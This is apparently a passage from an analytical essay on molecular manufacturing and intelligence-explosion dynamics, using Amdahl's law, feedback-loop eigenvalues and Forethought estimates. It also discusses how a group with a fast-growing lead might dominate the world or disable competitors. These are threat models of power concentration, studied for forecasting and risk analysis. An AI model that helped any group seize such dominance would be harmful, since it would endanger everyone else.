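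Drexler is more cautious than his title suggests. He says the chain of necessary developments is long, and that readers can largely set these prospects aside for now because AI will first transform robotics, manufacturing and research in more ordinary ways. But he expects design to be the bottleneck again, with AI determining the pace, whereas titotal expects the bottleneck to be laboratory work.

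### Can intelligence replace experiment?

AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape in minutes or hours, which can replace months of work. But it learned from a public collection of structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable collection exists for reactions that a machine causes by pushing molecules together, so AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence than it may seem that AI could get molecular manufacturing built.

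Physics could in principle supply the missing data. The equations of quantum mechanics describe every chemical reaction, but they are too hard to solve exactly except in very simple cases, so chemists rely on approximations. Computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons for one common method, and with the seventh power for one of the most accurate methods. A million times more computing power would let chemists simulate something 100 times larger with the first method, but only about 7 times larger with the second.

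AI can help by learning to imitate these calculations. Machine-learned force fields predict the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the methods they imitate. One model that learned from crystals also worked well for liquids and gases. But a model that learns from approximate calculations usually copies their errors, and someone has to do experiments to find out where those errors matter.

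CBN's carbon pair is a good example. The pair is bonded to the tool's germanium atom and to the silicon, and one of these bonds has to break when the tool pulls away. Cowie and colleagues calculated a strength of 5.20 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.14 for the silicon bond, a difference of about 1 percent. These figures suggest that the silicon bond should break and the carbon should stay on the tool, but in the experiments the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement gives the right result, but the paper presents it as an explanation, which is easier to produce than a correct prediction.

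Better thinking would still have saved a lot of time. The company raised the success rate for placing carbon from 54 to 93 percent by preparing the silicon differently, and it made silicon removal reliable by redesigning the tool. A superhuman chemist might have had both ideas in an afternoon. It would have needed experiments to confirm them, but perhaps far fewer than the company ran. It could also choose designs easier to predict, with parts so large, stiff and slow that small errors in the calculations don't matter. This would help more with gears and arms than with the reactions that make them, where small differences in energy can decide the outcome.

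Yudkowsky's scenario needs much more than this. The proteins have to assemble correctly, the first factory has to work, and so do the machines it builds, all with little or no chance to learn from failure. No law of physics rules this out, and it's hard to set limits on something far more intelligent than people, but the experience so far is evidence against it. Moriarty's group made little progress in ten months of work on diamond, because diamond surfaces are hard to prepare and a tip that loses its shape on one is slow to repair. The project's simulations of tools didn't help with either problem. Intelligence can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but there is much less reason to think it can reduce the number to almost none.

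### Work out the speed-up

Suppose a programme to build a molecular factory would take people ten years, with 80 percent of the time spent waiting for laboratory work and 20 percent on design. AI then makes design 100 times faster. Amdahl's law gives:

speed-up = 1 / (0.80 + 0.20/100) = 1 / 0.802, or about 1.25

The two years of design shrink to about a week, but the eight years in the laboratory remain. Even instant design would save only a few more days.

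The 80 percent figure is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If Drexler is right that design is the bottleneck, and design takes 80 percent of the time, the same AI would make the programme 4.8 times as fast and finish it in about two years. If laboratory work takes 95 percent of the time, the programme would be only 1.05 times as fast. Nobody has published a breakdown of how time is spent in a programme like this, though CBN could probably estimate one from its own records.

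AI would also change the laboratory work. The table keeps the original 80 percent and the hundredfold gain in design, and adds other improvements.

| Improvement in the laboratory | Total speed-up | Length of a ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 times | 8 years |
| Ten laboratories share half of the work | 2.3 times | 4.4 years |
| Better simulation removes half of the experiments | 2.5 times | 4 years |
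| Both | 4.5 times | 2.2 years |
| Better simulation removes nine-tenths of the experiments | 12 times | 10 months |

Parallel laboratories help most when there are many separate things to try, such as hundreds of possible tool molecules, and much less when each experiment depends on the last. In the second row, the half of the work that must be done in order still takes four years, so a thousand laboratories would finish only about five months sooner than ten. CBN also had to develop its own microscopes, and other laboratories would need time to build them and learn to use them. An AI company could start that work early, but it couldn't use molecular factories to speed it up.

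Better simulation avoids this limit because it can replace experiments, including those that depend on others. The best evidence about how many experiments AI could save comes from a different field, AI research. In *TasteVal*, the best model needed 2.3 times less computing than human experts to get equally good results. If the same held for molecular tools, the programme would be about 2.9 times as fast. Future models will probably do better, but chemistry has less data and slower feedback than AI research.

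AI could also shorten each experiment. CBN's scientists repeatedly identify the state of a tool from its picture, decide how far to move it and inspect the result. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to sort these pictures, and Moriarty has suggested using it to prepare tips and position atoms. A system that did all this could run day and night. It would do less to speed up steps such as making new molecules and preparing surfaces, unless robots took those over too.

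Starting from titotal's 60 years, the table gives about 48 years with faster design alone, 13 with both laboratory improvements, and 5 if simulation removes nine-tenths of the experiments. These are not forecasts, because the 60 years is itself a guess, and CBN's results suggest it may be too long. For a factory to be built within a year of superintelligence, laboratory work would have to become about 55 times as fast if we start from 60 years, on top of the hundredfold gain in design. If we start from ten years, it would have to become about 8 times as fast, which is much easier to imagine.

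The last stage, building a machine that makes all its own parts, is the hardest to include in any such estimate. Nobody knows what would go wrong with the first such machine, so placing a few carbon atoms reliably gives little information about how long it would take to build.

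## Put the software and hardware loops together

Companies would keep improving their chips while AI improved their software. Better software gives them more and better AI researchers, who can work on chips as well as algorithms. Better chips then let them run more AI researchers and more experiments. The software and hardware loops might therefore accelerate together, even if each would slow down on its own.

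### Two weak loops

Suppose a 1 percent gain in software enlarges the AI workforce enough to produce a further gain of 0.8 percent. Then r is 0.8, and each round's gain is smaller than the last. Hardware has an r of 0.7, so its gains shrink faster. Starting from a 1 percent gain in each, the gains ten rounds later are 0.11 percent for software and 0.03 percent for hardware.

Now let each kind of progress also feed the other at 0.25:

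| | From 1% better software | From 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Further gain in software | 0.8% | 0.25% |
| Further gain in hardware | 0.25% | 0.7% |

In the next round, software gains 0.8 + 0.25, or 1.05 percent, and hardware gains 0.95 percent. After ten rounds, software gains 1.14 percent and hardware 0.94 percent, and both gains are still growing slightly.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to an economy with many kinds of research. The test is to list how strongly each kind of progress feeds itself and the others, then find the table's dominant eigenvalue. This is the factor by which the gains grow from one round to the next, once the balance between them has settled. Growth accelerates if it is above 1. For two loops that feed themselves at *a* and *d* and each other at *b* and *c*:

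dominant eigenvalue = (a + d)/2 + √(((a − d)/2)² + b × c)

In the example, this is 0.75 + √(0.0025 + 0.0625), or about 1.005, so growth only just sustains itself.

A quicker check for two loops that fade alone is to compare the product of their shortfalls from 1 with the product of their cross-effects. Software falls short by 0.2 and hardware by 0.3, which multiply to 0.06. The cross-effects are 0.25 each, which multiply to 0.0625. This is slightly more than 0.06, so the pair sustains itself. If both cross-effects were 0.24, the pair would fade.

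| Software's effect on hardware | Hardware's effect on software | Dominant eigenvalue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | Fades |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.005 | Just sustains itself |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.15 | Accelerates |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | Fades |

In the bottom row, hardware improves software a lot but software doesn't improve hardware, so the eigenvalue is no higher than software's own 0.8. AI was close to this situation for years, because faster chips made much better models possible but the models did little to improve chips. As Chan and colleagues note, better chips have long powered chip-design tools, but people still did most of the thinking.

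### Putting in real estimates

Nobody has measured the cross-effects, but existing estimates give a rough idea of how much AI would have to help with hardware. Ho and Whitfill estimate an r of 0.95 for OpenAI, which falls to about 0.3 when chips are fixed. So if AI does all the software research, 1 percent better software supports about 0.3 percent more software progress. A 1 percent increase in computing power supports 0.95 percent more, because it lets more AIs run and lets them do more experiments.

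For AI chips, the historical r is about 5. Suppose AI labour has a 10 percent weight in chip research, with people and equipment making up the rest. Better software and more computing power both enlarge the AI workforce, so 1 percent more of either supports 5 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, more hardware progress. With both loops running, the dominant eigenvalue is about 1.1, so progress would not fade as it would with software alone (0.3) or hardware alone (0.5).

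The weight would have to be above about 8 percent for growth to accelerate, or above about 17 percent if the r for chips is 2.5. Both figures assume that spending on chips stays constant, so computing power grows only as fast as chips improve.

Davidson and colleagues found that even less automation could be enough. In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, growth became infinite within six years when AI did all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Their model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. It allows for bottlenecks, but these don't change the result as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

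The condition about new tasks is important. Complete automation of software research is already a very strong assumption, and work in chip factories may be much harder to automate than work on a computer. The infinity comes from the equations and is not a realistic forecast. The more useful finding is that a small contribution from AI in many fields could matter a great deal once software research is automated.

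### Whether is not when

The eigenvalue test does not include delays, so the table and the answer would be the same if every chip factory took twice as long to build.

If gains grow by 15 percent a round, as in the row with cross-effects of 0.4, they double about every five rounds. That takes about 15 months if each round lasts three months, or about 15 years if each round lasts three years.

Software and hardware also have rounds of different lengths. While a company spends three years building a chip factory, its software could go through 12 three-month rounds. With an r of 0.8 and no help from new chips, the gains would shrink to about 7 percent of their original size by the last round. Software progress would then speed up again when the factory opens. So even if the two loops accelerate together in the long run, progress could look for years like a series of bursts that each die out.

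### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) splits the hardware loop into two. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes machines that TSMC needs. In the chip production loop, robots also do the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

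| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months to train a new model | 50% | 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold |

The loops with the longest delays are also the most likely to accelerate. Forethought argues that in chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. That is enough for steady growth, so any improvement in the robots would make growth accelerate. This isn't guaranteed for software, because twice as many researchers may not find twice as many good ideas.

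The chance of acceleration rises to 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and to 90 percent for all three loops. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be 82.5 percent, even if neither helped the other. Forethought's lower figure of 75 percent therefore implies that the loops tend to succeed or fail together. That seems reasonable, since AI that was poor at choosing experiments would slow both kinds of research.

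These odds are judgments, and they leave out regulation and war. Forethought published them with explanations in words, and said that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with others, were still working on the mathematics.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because AI companies can watch their own staff and collect whatever training data they need. Much of the expertise in chip research passes from person to person inside other companies, and many of the experiments are physical, so a program can't check the results. Some chip improvements could still arrive fairly quickly. A factory can often start making a new Nvidia design without new equipment, whereas an advance in ASML's machines has no effect until someone has built and installed the new machines.

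### Where molecular manufacturing fits

Molecular manufacturing would be an extreme form of the two hardware loops. The rod-logic processors that Drexler designed would use about 7,000 times less energy per operation than an H100. This gain in chip technology would account for almost four of the six factors of ten that Forethought thinks are available.

Factories that copy themselves are an extreme form of chip production. They wouldn't raise Forethought's limit of 10^5, which depends on how much energy people can capture on Earth, but they could reach it much sooner. A 10^5-fold increase takes about 17 doublings. That would take more than 12 years at the recent doubling time of nine months, and about four months at a doubling time of one week. Finding the land and building the power supply would probably take much longer than four months.

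There may be several stages in between. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI would first design robots and manage the people who build them, so growth would speed up gradually at first. The new industry would then produce more power and chips for AI. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a sequence from human labour directed by AI, to machines that can reproduce without people, and then to atomically precise manufacturing. They consider weekly doubling times and think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

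If that sequence is right, ordinary robots that build ordinary factories could start a hardware explosion, though more slowly, even if Drexler's molecular manufacturing turns out to be impossible.

### Three orders of arrival

**If the software explosion comes first**, AI becomes far better than people at research while the world's factories are much the same as today. It then designs better chips, robots and perhaps molecular factories. Suppose the software explosion takes a year, and AI then cuts the time needed to develop a molecular factory from ten years to 2.2. The factory would arrive about three years after the explosion began. Cutting the time that much would require both parallel laboratories and much better simulation.

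With this order, people would get the least warning of very capable AI, perhaps only months, and most of the early signs would be in private data at a few companies. They would get more warning of the factories, because somebody would have to build laboratories and buy equipment first. But that warning might not help much, since people would have to act on it while dealing with AI more capable than they are.

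**In the molecular-manufacturing-first scenario**, people, perhaps with help from today's kind of AI, build molecular factories before AI can do most AI research. The public would notice the factories transforming industry, but there could still be very little warning before software progress sped up. Companies would have so many chips that, once AI could do the research, they could immediately run a huge AI workforce and all its experiments. In the Jones model with λ at 0.5, 13,000 times as many AI researchers with 13,000 times as much compute would make software progress more than 100 times as fast. Steps that have to happen in order, such as training, would reduce that speedup.

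This order looked more plausible in 2008 than it does now. AI already does a substantial part of AI research, while the best molecular tools have made only tiny patterns of atoms.

**Gradual progress in both.** AI takes over more of software and chip research each year, robots take over more factory work, and molecular tools improve slowly. In Forethought's version, software and chip technology aren't strong enough to cause an explosion, even together. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because factories take so long to build, but it eventually becomes extremely fast.

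This order gives the most warning, probably years, and much of the evidence would be public because chip factories and power stations are hard to hide. But it would be hard to know when to act. Burtsev's result that a whole industry can cross the threshold even when no single company has also applies here. A chip company and an AI company might each see only a modest gain from the other's products while the two together were already accelerating.

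Forethought also describes a mixed, "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about 1,000-fold in a burst and then slows down until hardware catches up. The slowdown would be the best time to prepare for the hardware phase, but governments might take it as proof that the danger had passed. If software instead improved a million-fold or more, Forethought thinks AI might shorten the delays in chip-making so much that nobody would notice a pause.

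### Could one group take the lead?

Yudkowsky considered this question in "Total Nano Domination", an essay from the 2008 debate with Hanson. He began by asking why no company or country had used its lead in computing to take over the world. He answered that computer makers depend on everyone else. Engelbart could improve his own software, but he had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company, and he couldn't improve either.

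A molecular factory could make its own parts, and perhaps its own solar panels, so its owner could reinvest every improvement without waiting for suppliers. Yudkowsky thought that someone who took a modern computer back to 1950 probably couldn't use it to conquer the world, but someone with a future molecular factory and a library of designs might.

The value of a lead depends on how fast the leader is growing. The table assumes that every group follows the same growth curve and that nobody runs out of power or materials.

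| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 2% | 26% |
| 1 month | 17% | 8 times |
| 1 week | 2 times | about 8,000 times |

Yudkowsky nevertheless thought a gradual and fairly safe development was possible, for two reasons. Factories might become able to copy themselves in stages, making 25 percent of their own parts, then 50, 90 and 99 percent. Several countries would then have nearly complete versions, along with all their existing weapons, when the first country succeeded. A self-copying factory also wouldn't be enough to rule the world. Its owner would need working designs for weapons or surveillance, and Yudkowsky expected debugging them to take enormous effort.

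Yudkowsky then imagined adding digital researchers. These were emulations, or software copies of human brains, running on molecular computers at 10,000 times human speed. A group that got them working one day before its rivals would gain about a year of research in the first hour. If the emulations used that year to become ten times faster, the second hour would give the group more than a decade of research. Yudkowsky didn't consider this scenario likely, because he expected someone to build a dangerous AI on the same computers first. He used it to argue that races become less stable as one group controls more of its own supply chain and research.

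Hanson (1999) had already criticised the idea of a self-sufficient factory. *Dreams of Autarky* argued that futurists greatly underestimate how much people gain from a worldwide division of labour. It also argued that small independent groups become more capable over time, but that groups that trade do too, and stay far ahead. Hanson added that Drexler's factory would have to automate quality control, waste management and recovery from errors in a single device. He made a similar point about where factories would be in 2008, writing that "there is no general law of increasingly local production", in a passage quoted by the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea.

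In *Total Tech Wars*, his direct reply to the emulation scenario, he accepted that a group could gain enormous wealth by making the last breakthrough in brain emulation when computers were already much cheaper than human workers. But he objected to treating the race as a war that only one side could survive. Belief in total war can be self-fulfilling, because each side has to prepare for it if it thinks the other side believes in it. Most winners in business spend their gains within a system of law and property, and rarely hurt others much. Anyone who thinks a particular technology will be different has to explain why.

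Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, thought any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would take over a company with such a lead. He also pointed out that if people could control emulations well enough to keep their own property safe, a government could use obedient emulations to dominate everyone else.

Hanson's argument about trade is convincing for the years before anyone has a complete factory. A group that tried to make everything itself would fall behind groups that bought the best chips, instruments and software from specialists. The argument is weaker once someone has a complete factory. If that factory can double every week without suppliers, trade would have to bring very large benefits to justify waiting months for a shipment. The leader would still soon need huge amounts of land and electricity, which it would have to get from others by agreement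 or by force. During the debate, a reader argued that if there is an upper limit to what technology can do, a 30-minute lead only means reaching it 30 minutes earlier. The reply was that 30 minutes might be long enough to disable every competitor.

Forethought expects power to be spread more widely the more an intelligence explosion depends on hardware. It expects a software explosion to favour the United States, and possibly a single company, because most AI chips and leading developers are there. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power if the explosion also depended on better chip technology, and robot factories would add countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A molecular factory that needed no suppliers would instead concentrate power, because its owner wouldn't depend on any of those countries. It would also be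 much harder to monitor than today's few leading chip factories.

### Don't count the same gain twice

Treating molecular manufacturing as a second, separate route to an intelligence explosion can be misleading. Suppose someone gives a software explosion a 50 percent chance in the next ten years, and molecular factories a 20 percent chance. If these were independent routes, the chance of at least one would be 60 percent.

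But if nobody can build the factories that soon without superintelligent help, the whole 20 percent lies inside the 50 percent, and the total is still 50. The factories would only extend an explosion that software had started. If there were also a 2 percent chance of building them when no software explosion happens, the total would rise to at most 51 percent, because the factories would still have to cause an explosion. Hanson's point that a self-sufficient factory needs very advanced AI is therefore a reason to give the separate route little weight.

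However, if AI well short of superintelligence were useful enough in the laboratory to help people build molecular factories, the extra computing power could help start an intelligence explosion. The evidence for this would be faster laboratory work on molecular tools now, rather than calculations of what a finished factory could do.

The same mistake can affect the eigenvalue test. OpenAI's r of 0.95 already includes the benefit of having more chips. Someone who uses 0.95 as software's effect on itself, then adds another 0.95 for hardware's effect on software, counts the chips twice. When AI labour has a weight of 5 percent in chip research, this error raises the dominant eigenvalue from about 0.8 to 1.2, so two loops that should fade together appear to accelerate.

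Forethought's million-fold limit for chip technology already includes the 7,000-fold saving from rod logic, so multiplying the two would count that saving twice and overstate the possible gain as seven billion-fold.
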